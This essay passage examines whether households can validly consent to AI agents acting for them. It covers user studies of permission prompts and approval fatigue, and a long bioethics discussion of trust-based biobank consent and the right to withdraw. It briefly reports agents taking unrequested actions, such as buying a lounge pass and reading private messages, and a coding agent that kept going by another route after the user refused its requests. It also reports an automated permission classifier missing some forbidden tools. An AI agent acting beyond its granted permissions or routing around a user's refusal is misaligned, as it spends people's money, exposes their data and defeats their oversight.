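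*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people protect themselves better if they set rules in advance. In the study, 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry supervised an imaginary agent through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

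One group approved or refused each action. In the second, an AI reviewer approved some actions and passed the rest to the user, including all seven that went too far. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private data.

| Who decided | Requests during the day | Unrequested actions blocked |
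|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI reviewer, then the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until a request came, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. People who were asked about every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones.

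The reason the rule-setters were more permissive is unclear. They may have assumed that anything that got past their rules was probably fine. Some of the most cautious saw no requests because they had chosen "never", but this cannot explain much of the difference, because 31 of the 35 rule-setters received a request for the lounge pass. Of those 31, 61% approved it, compared with 32% of the people asked to approve every action. Yan also recruited some of the rule-setters separately, so people were not assigned to groups fully at random.

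Approving an unrequested action can be reasonable. Every rule-setter who was offered a call to the airport to confirm the flight accepted, and many travellers would welcome one. But nearly half also approved a public post announcing that they were away from home. The rule-setters felt about as much in control as everyone else, so a provider could not tell from customer satisfaction whether its permission settings protected people.

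Five of the 18 actions in Yan's study fit no category, and under the rule-setters' system the agent carried them out automatically. Yan built separate software that sends unclassified actions to the user instead, which is safer when the agent controls real money. That software used a language model to sort tools into categories, and on a test set with many deliberately difficult tools, it failed to stop 14% of those that a "never" rule should have blocked. A household that forbids its agent to borrow is therefore also relying on software to classify a lender's "flexible payment" as a loan.

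### How people answer repeated requests

Professional users don't always read permission requests closely either. Of the software practitioners who answered the permission questions in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One said that having to click every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster" with an agent.

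Respondents reported being more selective about risky actions. About three-quarters said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. People probably overstate how careful they are in self-reports like these.

Usage data from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, suggest that approval can become a habit. The agent used to ask by default before every file write and command, and users approved 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In August 2026 the company made automatic review the default for most individual and team plans. Before then, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% as they gained experience, according to a summary of Anthropic's research by CFA UK, a professional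 body for investment staff. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have moved from checking each step to stepping in when something looked wrong.

In a test that the software company Hyrax describes in a blog post, testers caught a dangerous command in only 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), while an automatic reviewer caught 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more requests. These results are better evidence of carelessness than a 97% approval rate, since most of the requests people approved may have been harmless.

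Anthropic has an interest in these results, because it sells the agent and says that teams using automatic review complete about 25% more work. Even so, its figures fit what the practitioners reported. Automatic review may well prevent more accidents than a tired user does, but the user has not decided on the actions it lets through. The reviewer is also an AI system, so the user now relies on two systems they cannot fully understand.

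People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual requests. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Part of the difference may be that plans contain more mistakes, or that rejecting one is an easy way to ask for changes. But a plan also shows what the agent is trying to achieve, which is easier to judge than one command out of fifty.

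*Let the Agent Do It?* also concludes that providers should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference. If a household approves twelve small transfers without looking, its approvals reflect fatigue rather than permission for the agent to start making such transfers without asking. The provider should ask whether the household wants to change the rule.

### How often the household's agent should ask

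A household with a well-designed agent could have very few questions to answer. Suppose the agent takes sixty steps in one month, including switching the home insurance.

| Step | Times in the month | Rule | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read account balances and policies | 30 | Allow | 0 |
| Collect an insurance quote | 20 | Allow | 0 |
| Move up to £200 between the household's own accounts | 6 | Allow | 0 |
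| Move a larger sum between those accounts | 1 | Ask | 1 |
| Send a medical or claims record to a company | 1 | Ask | 1 |
| Sign a new policy and cancel the old one | 2 | Ask once about both | 1 |
| Borrow money or touch a pension | 0 | Never | 0 |

The household would get three questions instead of sixty. By contrast, an assistant that handled every day like the one in Yan's study would produce 540 requests in a thirty-day month if the user approved each action, and about 327 under the rules people wrote for themselves. The household would get fewer partly because its assistant has a narrower job, and partly because its rules use "allow" and "never" for most steps. People who are unsure may prefer "ask", so the provider should offer sensible starting rules and explain what each one permits.

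If the only restriction is a limit of £200 per transfer, the agent could move £2,000 in ten transfers, so the household should also set a monthly limit. Whether an action can be undone matters as much as the amount. The household can often cancel a new insurance policy within the first days, but its old insurer may not take it back on the same terms. The agent should therefore ask before it cancels the old policy, and show the price, the excess and any cover the household would lose. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission requests tell users whether they can undo an action and how.

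A refusal also needs a clear scope. One practitioner in that study refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. He could not tell whether it was still staying within his limits. If the household turns down a policy because it lacks flood cover, the agent should not propose one that lacks theft cover, or treat the refusal as applying only to that insurer. The household needs to be able to say "never reduce our cover" as well as "not this policy".

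Model updates are hard to fit into this scheme, because a household could hardly answer a monthly question such as "Do you accept version 14?" Jenkins and colleagues treat three questions as open: when one approval is enough, what evidence should justify a new one, and who should be able to suspend it. It would be reasonable to ask the household only when an update gives the agent a new power, loosens a promised limit or, in an independent reviewer's tests, changes how the agent treats the family's cover. For example, the provider might ask, "The agent can now buy shares. Do you want to allow this?" A notice would be enough for other updates that had been through the tests.

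These settings let the household decide what the agent may do, how much it may spend and when it must stop. Finer choices give the user more of what valid consent requires, because they specify more exactly what the user permits and limit what can go wrong.

But it does not explain how the agent chooses within those limits. In the month above, the agent collects twenty quotes and asks the family about one. The family can check that policy's price and cover, and may sensibly approve it, but has no say in how the agent rejected the other nineteen. If the agent showed three quotes, the family would have a real choice between them, but the agent would still have picked the three. The family could look through all twenty itself, but that would take most of an afternoon and is the work it wanted to delegate. Otherwise, as with a broad mandate, it has to rely on tests, the agent's record and the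 provider's word.

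## Whether trust can take the place of information

Many biobank donors give trust-based consent, meaning they agree because they trust whoever is asking rather than because they have weighed the details. A household that takes a provider's word for how its AI agent will behave is doing much the same. This kind of consent is common, but that does not make it valid. If it can be valid, users might be able to delegate decisions to an opaque agent without the explanation that nobody can give them.

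### What donors rely on

Dixon-Woods, Kocman and colleagues (2017), in *A qualitative study of participants’ views on re-consent in a longitudinal biobank*, interviewed 24 people who had joined Generation Scotland, a biobank with more than 30,000 volunteers. Twenty-two remembered few details of how they had consented, but they were certain that the process had been sound because otherwise they would not have agreed. Their certainty is weak evidence that the process was sound, since someone who had signed carelessly could say the same thing years later.

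The volunteers still looked for what the researchers call "warrants of trust", signs that the project was worthwhile, that it had proper safeguards and that nobody was taking advantage of them. They saw consent as a bargain with the researchers and did not think they had given them an "open ticket".

The interviewers tested the limits of this bargain by asking about an imaginary biobank for heart disease. When they described a plan to compare its data with police records, 17 of the 24 volunteers wanted the biobank to ask for consent again because the plan seemed risky, either for them or for the research. Only four saw a risk in a study of diet and educational achievement, though others thought it needed new consent because it was not really medical. The volunteers did not all agree about any plan. They liked the idea of an oversight committee, but where a plan seemed risky they still wanted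 the biobank to ask them directly. "I must know that I am free to stop," one said. Only 24 of the 90 people invited accepted, and all were long-term volunteers, so the interviews probably missed people who trusted the biobank less.

*All you Need is Trust?* (Jayasinghe, Chamika and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people in Colombo, Sri Lanka, recruited from those who had agreed or refused to give genetic samples to a biobank. Few could explain what genetic research was, and many knew that they didn't understand it. Instead, they tried to work out whether they could trust the researchers. Criminals in the area had been getting into people's homes by posing as researchers, so participants wanted to see identity cards and know which institution was behind the study. One man asked a doctor, who confirmed that the programme existed and had government approval. A woman who was not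 fully convinced by the interviewer's legal documents told him, "I trust you by the way you talk now."

A doctor's confirmation is much better evidence than a pleasant way of talking, which a fraudster can learn. Participants also valued written information partly as a sign that the researchers had nothing to hide. One woman felt safe because a letter had arrived before the visit. It may have helped her decide whether to open the door, even if it explained little about the genetics.

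Donors also differ in how much they trust. *Trust, Distrust and Co-Production* (Ducournau and Strand, 2009) describes a study in which Ducournau watched people join a DNA bank in southern France and interviewed 61 of them over the following days. About a third had what the researchers call "natural trust" in medicine and paid little attention to the information or the form. One had not read the information sheet because he assumed the doctor had a good reason for asking. Another third or so read the sheet, asked questions and found the answers reassuring. Fewer than a quarter distrusted the research, and some of them thought the form was there to protect the researchers from blame.

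Even the distrustful donors signed the form. Ducournau and Strand explain this partly with the sociologist Brian Wynne's idea of "virtual trust", in which people behave as if they trusted someone because the alternative seems intolerable. A patient in a village with only one doctor, for example, may have little choice but to trust that doctor. A signature looks the same whether the person trusts the institution or has given up looking for another option, so a provider cannot infer from a large number of sign-ups that its users trust it.

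### Four tests of trust-based consent

In 2017 Nana Kongsholm, who later co-wrote the defence of blanket consent, and Klemens Kappel argued that consent based on trust is not morally inferior to consent based on information. BioEdge's *Trust me, I'm a doctor* reports that they judged both by four values that consent should protect: autonomy, voluntariness, non-manipulation and non-exploitation. They concluded that trust-based consent can protect all four at least as well under appropriate conditions, including that the trusted person or institution is in fact trustworthy.

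On autonomy, Kongsholm and Kappel point out that people often act on a proposal because they trust whoever made it, even when their own well-being is at stake. Someone might let a trusted mechanic replace a part they have never heard of. In the right circumstances, people don't consider this irresponsible, and Kongsholm and Kappel see no relevant difference between this and joining medical research on trust. Wilkinson and Levy (2024), in *Scaffolding informed consent*, likewise argue that people depend deeply on what others know when they exercise their autonomy. Even a patient who reads a whole consent form has to trust its figures, because she did not run the trials herself.

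This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that autonomous people must work everything out for themselves, but handing savings to an agent may not resemble going to the mechanic. The car owner gets the car back the same afternoon and can take it elsewhere next time, while the agent keeps making decisions and the household may not notice a bad one for years. Relying on someone else's judgement can be an autonomous choice, but the longer the arrangement lasts, the more it matters that the household can reconsider it.

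Trust does not seem to threaten voluntariness in itself, since trusting an adviser does not force anyone to follow the advice. Cases of virtual trust are more difficult. The French donors could refuse without losing their medical care, so their consent was probably voluntary despite their doubts. The patient in the village is in a worse position because he has no second doctor to turn to, and a longer information sheet would not change that.

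*Can AI Respect Patient Autonomy?* treats voluntariness as a limit on how far doctors may relax informed consent for opaque AI. It draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, which understands freedom as non-domination. On that view, people are unfree if someone has unchecked power over them, even if that person uses it kindly. A provider that could do as it liked with the household's savings would therefore dominate the household even if it never cheated. The household's trust would not change this, but outside checks on the provider or a practical way to leave would.

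Manipulation is a more serious problem, because a provider can produce trust deliberately. It can advertise, give the agent a warm voice, and have it remember the birthdays of a customer's children. Berzuk and colleagues' work on social robots suggests that such features may influence even people who know what they are dealing with. Defenders of trust-based consent can reply that information can manipulate people too. A provider might truthfully announce that its customers save £300 a year on average and leave out the few who lost their cover. But a journalist or regulator can check that figure against the provider's records, and has no similar way to check a warm voice.

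*When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* suggests a way to distinguish fairly won trust from manufactured trust. People who trust someone do not specify everything that person may do, but they trust on the condition that the person's relevant actions and motives could be made transparent to them. The test is whether a user would still trust the provider after learning how it gained that trust. Most users would feel cheated if the provider chose the agent's voice because customers who like it ask fewer questions about fees, but few would mind if it chose the voice because elderly customers found it easier to follow. The test also works for an opaque agent, because the provider knows why it chose the voice even if no one can explain the model.

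The consent process can itself produce trust. *Proxies of Trustworthiness* lists consent among the ways research institutions try to show that they are trustworthy, along with anonymisation, public engagement, openness and accountability. One of the French donors said he did not need to sign anything, but he took the request for a signature as confirmation that the research was serious. He also had faith in public medical research. A user who trusts a provider only because it asked for her consent cannot rely on that trust to make her consent count, because the reasoning is circular and a dishonest provider can ask for consent too.

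Exploitation is a particular danger when the trusted person has something to gain. The physician Matthew Cote makes this objection in a comment on Segerdahl's *Consent based on trust rather than information?*, a post on a research-ethics blog. Cote argues that patients trust doctors to do what is best for them, but a doctor who runs a trial cannot promise that, because nobody yet knows whether the new treatment is better than the old one and the doctor needs participants to finish the study. Patients who join because they believe the doctor is thinking only of them are therefore mistaken. Cote is less worried about biobanks, where taking part adds little risk.

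A defender of trust-based consent can answer that patients can trust the doctor to describe the risks honestly and follow the protocol, both of which an ethics committee can check, without trusting the doctor to put them first. *Reconsidering Inducing Immunity?* argues more generally that trustworthiness is specific to a domain, so a trustworthy parent may be an untrustworthy scientist. A household could sensibly trust a provider to keep its bank statements secure but not trust it to choose an insurer that pays the provider commission. However, the household can make this distinction only if it knows about the commission. Trust in the provider's good will cannot replace that knowledge, because the commission is a reason to doubt the good will. The provider must either disclose the commission or stop taking it.

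### Trustworthiness as something to know

Robert Martin's *Trustworthiness as information* (2023) connects trust more directly with the understanding condition, concluding that trustworthiness can itself be information that satisfies it. Dougherty's version of the condition normally requires both a basic description of the act and its context. Martin argues that either can be enough when the question is whether consent has made an otherwise wrongful act permissible. He then turns to delegation, which also changes what other people may do. People who delegate often know neither which acts will follow nor their risks, and depend on trust instead.

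A man about to spend six months in Antarctica might ask his sister to look after his affairs. He cannot list the letters that will arrive or the bills she will have to dispute. But he knows that she is careful and honest, so he can expect her to pay the mortgage and not to sell his flat for her own gain. Knowing her character narrows down what he can expect her to do, much as a description would, and he can treat some risks as very unlikely.

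The household knows less than this even if it is right to trust its provider. An honest and careful provider will test its updates, report mistakes and refuse secret commissions. But the agent chooses the insurance policy, and even an honest provider's agent can make choices the provider did not expect. It is as though the sister had hired an assistant whose reasoning she could not follow. Her brother could still count on her to supervise the assistant and limit what it could spend, but knowing her good character would not help him much to predict how the assistant would handle a disputed bill.

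Dougherty's trapped refugee is a problem for Martin's view. *Contentment is not consent*, an article about the liberty of disabled people, uses the case to argue that good will cannot replace understanding. Even if the medic is kind and competent and the refugee sees this, the refugee still does not know about the risk of paralysis.

Martin's defenders could reply that the refugee never delegated anything and only accepted an offer to be pulled out. If the refugee had been able to say "I know you might hurt me, so do whatever you think best", the medic would much more plausibly have had permission. This seems right, but only because in that case the refugee knows that there is a choice to make, that it could end badly, and that the medic will make it. A household must know the equivalent facts about its agent, however much it trusts the provider and even if the provider deserves that trust.

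If a provider's trustworthiness counts as information, then a user who wrongly trusts the provider is misinformed. A household that trusts a provider which secretly sells its bank statements is as badly misled as one that has read a false privacy policy. False information can invalidate consent too, so this does not show that trust is a worse basis for consent than information. But misplaced trust can do wider damage, because someone who wrongly trusts the provider may not check any of the terms, while someone who believes one false statement about fees may still check the rest. Ducournau and Strand suspect that donors with natural trust might overlook a biobank's objectionable aims even if the information sheet stated them.

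Jayasinghe and colleagues also distinguish missing information from mistaken beliefs. They see no reason to treat consent based on trust as less valid, provided that the decision to trust is informed and the researchers deserve that trust. But some of the people they interviewed expected the biobank to test them for diseases and report the results. One woman expected this even though her information sheet had ruled it out. Jayasinghe and colleagues think researchers must actively correct such beliefs. Trust can make these beliefs harder to correct, because people who associate research with doctors may assume that researchers will treat them as a doctor would.

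### Institutions that protect the person

In *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024), Etye Steinberg accepts that informed consent is impossible for some AI systems that change how they work over time, because nobody can know what they will become. But people face the same radical ignorance elsewhere and still seem able to consent, so ignorance alone cannot always invalidate consent. Steinberg argues that whether it does depends on the institutions around the choice. If they protect a person's autonomy in certain ways, consent can be valid without being perfectly informed.

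Employment is a plausible example. A new employee agrees to follow instructions that nobody has written yet, from managers the company may not have hired. But the law limits what the company can demand, and she can complain to a tribunal or resign. Without those protections, signing the contract would be closer to selling herself into servitude.

Liberalism Rekindled's short profile *Etye Steinberg* describes the protections the philosopher has in mind as background norms. The word "background" suggests a difference from Martin's approach. The employee does not have to know whether her employer is trustworthy, because the law protects her either way. Similarly, a household whose bank enforces a spending cap does not need to know whether the provider would have respected one.

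The protections have to preserve the person's say over what happens as well as their welfare. A fund that repaid every loss an agent caused would protect the household's money, but the agent could still ignore the household's wishes. The Generation Scotland volunteers asked for the kind of protections Steinberg's approach seems to need. Most wanted to be able to exclude some uses of their data at the start. They also wanted the biobank to contact them again if it broke the original agreement, to include participants on a committee, and to let them leave. A household could ask its agent's provider for all of these.

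A spending cap or an independent review of each update protects users whether or not they know about it. But the rights to complain or to leave are of little use to people who do not know about them, and many biobank donors do not know that they can withdraw. So even on the institutional approach, the provider still has to tell users some things, mainly how to object and how to stop the agent.

Two proposals for biobanks show how donors and researchers might put such an arrangement into practice. In *Trusted consent and research biobanks* (2012), Boniolo, Di Fiore and Pece proposed that donors and scientists should have obligations to each other, with a "Third Party Authority" to make sure both sides meet them. In *A trust-based pact in research biobanks*, Sanchini, Bonizzi and colleagues later analysed a "Participation Pact" that the European Institute of Oncology, a cancer hospital in Milan,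 was already offering its patients. The third party matters because it gives donors someone to turn to other than the researchers they have trusted.

Although the pact is based on trust, patients receive quite a lot of information. According to Segerdahl, the hospital explains why it cannot say which projects will use a sample, describes the kinds of research the biobank supports, and tells patients that they can limit how researchers use their samples. Segerdahl is therefore puzzled by talk of trust-based consent as a separate form of consent. People would hardly believe what researchers told them without some trust, and researchers show that they deserve trust partly by informing people. A donor who answers "Thank you, I trust you, I don't need to know more" has declined information, which is different from never being offered it.

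Kongsholm and Kappel could accept most of this. They claim that a person may base the decision on trust, but this does not imply that researchers may withhold information. If a provider does not explain the agent's risks, it has no good answer when a user who trusted it later asks why it did not tell her about them.

The public also seems to think that information matters, but that consent can be valid without much of it. *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* describes an experiment in which people judged a woman's consent to donate her eggs to research. On a seven-point scale, they rated her consent 6.49 on average if she had received specific information, 5.79 if broad information, and 4.87 if none. Public opinion cannot settle whether consent is valid, and people may feel more strongly about eggs than about insurance. Still, even if philosophers accepted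 consent based on trust alone, a provider that relied on it could expect some users to feel wronged.

### Whether consent exists to promote trust

Some bioethicists think the main reason to ask for consent is to protect trust. Patients who fear that doctors will lie to them or treat them against their will may stay away from hospitals and refuse to join research. If protecting trust were the only purpose of consent, an AI provider whose users already trusted it would have little reason to tell them anything more.

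A case from the bioethics literature counts against this idea. A patient has refused a drug, and a nurse could add it to the drip while the patient sleeps. The drug would probably help, it leaves no trace, and nobody outside the medical team would ever know. Public trust in medicine would not suffer, yet the nurse would clearly wrong the patient. The wrong does not seem to shrink as discovery becomes less likely, which counts against the reply that such secrets sometimes come out and would then do enormous damage to trust.

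People can also trust too much. A provider that discloses a conflict of interest may deservedly lose some of its users' trust. If consent existed only to promote trust, the provider would have a reason to keep the conflict secret. This argument does not refute Kongsholm and Kappel, who treat trust as a possible basis for consent and do not claim that consent exists to create it. But it shows that a provider cannot justify not telling users about a risk by saying that it would only worry them.

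Ducournau and Strand go further, arguing that some distrust can be useful. They think that making trust the goal casts donors as people who know little and leave the decisions to experts. It is also risky for the biobank, because unexamined trust can suddenly turn into distrust. They would rather see donors share in decisions about research, and point to French patients with HIV or muscle disease who have helped to set its goals and methods. They admit that the few attempts to do this in biobanks have had discouraging results. Most households would not want to give up time to serve on a provider's oversight board either, but a few users could serve on behalf of the rest, as the volunteers in Scotland suggested for their own biobank.

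### Feelings, reasons and trustworthiness

These arguments leave unclear what would make trust-based consent valid. It could be a person's feeling of trust, her reasons for it, or the institution's trustworthiness. All three are usually present together, so it helps to consider two users for whom only some of them are.

Ruth and Colin both know that their AI agents can spend their money and sign contracts, and both have a rough idea of what could go wrong and what else they could do. Ruth trusts her agent's provider for good reasons. She has read an independent audit, checked that a regulator has licensed the company, and asked an insurance broker she knows. But the provider gave the auditor false records and takes secret commissions from insurers. Colin trusts his provider because he likes the agent's cheerful messages and the logo reminds him of his bank's. Those are bad reasons, but the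 provider happens to test every update, take no commissions and keep its promises.

| What makes the consent valid | Ruth's consent | Colin's consent |
|---|---|---|
| The trust the user feels | Valid | Valid |
| The user's reasons for trust | Valid | Invalid |
| The provider's trustworthiness | Invalid | Valid |

Ruth's trust explains why she agreed, but it does not show that the provider may act on her agreement. If feeling trust were enough, a fraudster could gain permission to take someone's money by deceiving them well.

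Ruth's reasons do not justify the provider's conduct either. She did everything anyone could ask of her, so nobody can blame her for the outcome. But the provider hid commissions that would have made her refuse, so by Dougherty's principle it cannot use her choice to justify what it does with her money.

If consent required good reasons, Colin's provider would wrong him each time its agent carried out his instructions. That seems too harsh. Some patients choose a surgeon because they like her voice, and she does not commit assault by operating on them if they know what the operation is and roughly what could go wrong. Colin was lucky in his choice of provider, but he knew what he was agreeing to because he knows the equivalent facts about his agent.

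Suppose instead that Colin had never found out what the agent could do or what might go wrong, because the app seemed so friendly that he did not think to ask. His trust then has to replace those facts, which he cannot learn from a cheerful message. The provider's good conduct does not help, since he has no evidence of it, and he is no better placed to decide than the refugee with the kind medic. On Martin's view, too, the provider's trustworthiness presumably counts as information for Colin only if he knows about it. A user who knows less about the agent needs better reasons to trust the provider.

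The provider must be trustworthy in whatever respect the user is relying on, and the user needs good reasons for any trust that takes the place of central facts. Feeling trust does not make consent more valid. A user who has read the audit and decides to go ahead despite feeling uneasy can consent as validly as one who feels no doubt.

Ruth's case is harder if the provider is honest but mistaken. Suppose it takes no commissions and tests every update carefully, but its agent has a flaw that no existing test could have revealed, and Ruth loses her flood cover. If the provider had told her that its tests might miss serious mistakes, and roughly how much she could lose, her consent would probably be valid, like that of people who join a drug trial knowing that it may have unknown risks. If it had sincerely assured her that the agent was safe, her consent would be doubtful even though nobody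 had lied to her, because she would have held a false belief about a major risk. The provider of an opaque agent should therefore tell users what its tests cannot rule out, including users who already trust it and have not asked.

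## Refusing, withdrawing and depending on the provider

A user who is told that an agent's tests may miss serious mistakes can act on the warning only by refusing the agent or stopping it later. Kongsholm and Kappel hold that consent based on trust can be as voluntary as consent based on information, which seems right if the person could have said no. But someone who consents on trust has not judged the details beforehand, so it matters a lot whether they can leave once the details come out.

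### Leaving as a remedy for ignorance

Codes of research ethics let participants leave a study, and Schaefer and Wertheimer (2010), in *The Right to Withdraw from Research*, try to explain why. They discuss a right to leave without penalty, since American courts would not force anyone to stay in a trial. Most agreements do not include such a right. For example, a furniture maker who promises a hotel 500 beds by June may have to pay if he changes his mind, and few people would object.

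Schaefer and Wertheimer think research differs in several ways. Researchers know far more about the risks than participants do, and no consent form can close that gap. Some burdens are hard for anyone to predict because they depend on how each participant experiences them. Researchers can recruit extra people in case some drop out, but a participant cannot spread the risk by joining many trials. Research may also intrude on the body. Finally, a right to leave helps the public trust researchers.

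These reasons are weaker when participants know what is coming. Schaefer and Wertheimer imagine a trial in which people only have to fill in three questionnaires over the year after their last treatment. The study is worthless without the answers, and answering is harmless. They think it might be acceptable for people to agree beforehand to a financial penalty for not finishing.

The household that hands its insurance and savings to an AI agent is in nearly the opposite position. The provider knows more than the household does, and neither knows how next year's model will behave. A provider with 100,000 customers can absorb the cost of a few bad switches more easily than a family with only one house can. An insurance policy does not intrude on anyone's body, but people can have a right to withdraw from ordinary purchases too. Schaefer and Wertheimer note that American law gives people three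 days to cancel a purchase, such as a vacuum cleaner, from a door-to-door seller. The seller cannot offer a discount to customers who give up that right.

Rothstein and colleagues point out that donors have to start the withdrawal themselves. Donors therefore need to notice a reason to leave and remember that they can. If an agent reduces a family's flood cover without telling them, the family has a good reason to leave but does not know it.

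### Whether people can give up the right

If participants could sign away the right to withdraw, researchers could require them to do so as a condition of joining. Schaefer and Wertheimer compare the ban on waiving this right to the minimum wage, which would protect nobody if employers could ask applicants to accept less. They still leave open whether the rules should allow exceptions.

Chwang (2008), in *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*, argues that people may sometimes waive this right. He imagines a test of a drug that is known to be safe but is so expensive that the researcher cannot afford to lose a single participant. Each person takes the drug and wears a clip on one finger for five minutes. The study cannot go ahead unless everyone promises to keep the clip on. Chwang adds that being able to waive a right is itself a freedom, so it is odd to forbid people to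 waive one in the name of autonomy. Helgesson and Johnsson (2005), in *The right to withdraw consent to research on biobank samples*, defend a right to withdraw but would let people waive it in certain cases.

Chwang's example is persuasive because so little can go wrong in five minutes with a safe drug. A household that promised never to dismiss its agent would be binding itself to a series of models that nobody has built yet. It can still sensibly make narrower commitments, such as letting the agent put money into a two-year savings account that charges for early withdrawals. The household is then committed to the bank for a known period, with a known charge for leaving early, but it can still dismiss the agent that chose the account.

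### What a biobank can undo

The right to withdraw began as a way to stop an experiment on someone's body. The Nuremberg Code, written after the trial of Nazi doctors, let participants end an experiment if continuing seemed impossible to them. Later codes let them leave at any time. Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of withdrawal*, trace this history and argue that "at any time" means less in a biobank. The donor gave blood years ago, so there is no procedure left to stop, and withdrawing can only prevent future uses of the samples and data.

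Melham and colleagues describe three levels of withdrawal that UK Biobank offered its donors.

| Level | Contact with the donor | New health records | Samples and data already held |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further contact | Ends | Continue to arrive | Remain available |
| No further access | Ends | Stop | Remain available |
| No further use | Ends | Stop | UK Biobank destroys the samples and closes the data to new research |

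Even a "no further use" withdrawal has limits. UK Biobank warned donors that it might not be able to trace every remnant of a sample it had sent out, and that it could not remove their data from finished analyses. HUNT, a large Norwegian health study, deletes the data and destroys the samples of people who withdraw, but lets ongoing projects keep what they have in de-identified form. *The ethical aspects of exposome research*, a review, says that people cannot withdraw anonymised samples, and reports an argument that scientists must be honest with donors about how much they can destroy.

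Shared copies are particularly hard to control because a donor who withdraws is relying on every institution that downloaded the data. UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* tells researchers to stop using the data of people who have withdrawn, except as its policy explicitly allows. But according to an expert comment published by the Science Media Centre, about 700 institutions had not yet confirmed in 2026 that they had deleted their downloaded data.

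People differ in how much they value the right to withdraw. *Cancer patient perceptions on the ethical and legal issues related to biobanking* reports that 62.6% of the patients surveyed wanted to be able to withdraw consent at any time, whereas only 28.8% of 600 Egyptian patients in another study believed in a right to withdraw their blood samples. Some people who see no reason to withdraw still want others to have the option.

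### The HUNT letter

Few studies have asked people why they left a biobank. Ursin, Ytterhus and colleagues (2020) did so in *If you give them your little finger*, a study of HUNT in Norway. HUNT had collected blood from 65,291 people who joined between 1995 and 1997. Genetic research later became much more practical, and people disagreed about whether the original consent covered it. In 2002 HUNT wrote to tell participants that it might use their blood for genetic research and to remind them that they could withdraw. It took silence as consent, and 1,187 people (1.9%) withdrew their samples.

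Two years later, Ursin and colleagues sent interview invitations to 573 of the people who had left. Eight took part, seven in two group discussions and one alone. Another eight agreed to come to a third group but did not turn up.

Commercial use worried the eight most. They had wanted to help with research for the common good and doubted that HUNT could stop companies from steering it towards profit. One was willing to take part if the research was publicly funded. They also worried about surveillance by future governments, about where their data would end up, and about consent so broad that it seemed to have no limits. One man had written to HUNT with questions, found the reply arrogant, and concluded that HUNT was asking him to trust people he no longer trusted.

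Ursin and colleagues also held five group discussions with people who had stayed, who described very similar fears about foreign companies getting hold of the samples and insurers wanting the data. But they believed that HUNT would set the right limits. Ursin and colleagues call this attitude confidence rather than trust, a distinction they borrow from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann.

However, most of those who had left gave new blood samples when they joined HUNT's next round, between 2006 and 2008. Ursin and colleagues see strong indications that these people had originally withdrawn because they misunderstood the letter. Someone used to ordinary consent forms might have replied in order to stay in. Some may also have changed their minds.

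Interviews with eight people out of 573 can show that certain reasons for leaving exist, but not how common those reasons are. The eight were probably unusual, since a person who had left by mistake would have had little to tell an interviewer. The interviews therefore don't show that 1,187 Norwegians left because of commercial use. But they are consistent with a Dutch study, *Trust in Centralized Large-Scale Data Repository*, in which worries about a biobank's aims and the range of its research also seemed to influence people who withdrew. The groups who stayed show that people can share the fears of those who leave and still remain in a biobank.

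If many of the people who answered the letter misunderstood it, many of those who did not answer may also have misunderstood it, or never opened it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view that silence expresses consent only where a convention gives it that meaning, as when a patient watches a nurse approach with a syringe and does not protest. An unanswered letter is much weaker evidence of consent. Defenders of "presumed consent" can say that most people would have agreed if asked. That may be true, and it may be a reason to allow the research, but it does not show that they did agree.

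An AI provider would have the same problem if it emailed its users, "From Monday your agent can buy shares unless you tell us otherwise." It could not tell whether users who didn't reply had agreed or hadn't read the email.

### Grudging trust

People may also stay because they see no better option. Meagher and colleagues (2018), in *Grudging Trust and the Limits of Trustworthy Biorepository Curation*, call this kind of cooperation "grudging trust". They were responding to Kraft and colleagues, who had used focus groups to advise American biobank projects on governance. Kraft and colleagues took the discussions to support a shift from giving donors more control over their samples to making the biobank more worthy of deciding for them. Meagher and colleagues doubt that the discussions show how much control people would actually hand over.

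This is a fair objection. A person who says "I suppose we have to rely on the committee" wants a good committee, but may want a veto even more. Staying with an AI provider, like the "virtual trust" of some French donors, does not necessarily mean that customers are happy with it.

### When the alternatives are bad

Philosophers disagree about whether consent is voluntary when a person has no decent alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. Nobody threatens him, so on the usual definition nobody coerces him. Some philosophers still consider his consent involuntary because he has no decent option.

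This seems to prove too much. A rich woman who will die unless she takes a drug with horrible side effects has no decent option either, but surely her doctor may give her the drug if she agrees. Nor does it seem to matter that the man's situation results from injustice and the woman's from disease. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, American military doctors could rightly amputate limbs to save people who consented, even if some had been injured because builders ignored safety rules.

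Miller and Wertheimer suggest that consent fails to be voluntary only when the offer itself unfairly reduces a person's options. A robber who says "your money or your life" takes away the option of keeping both, while the researchers in the poor man's case give him an additional option. This explains the examples well, though perhaps not completely. If the researchers gave the man the drug whether or not he joined the trial, his decision to join would seem more voluntary, even though their original offer took nothing from him.

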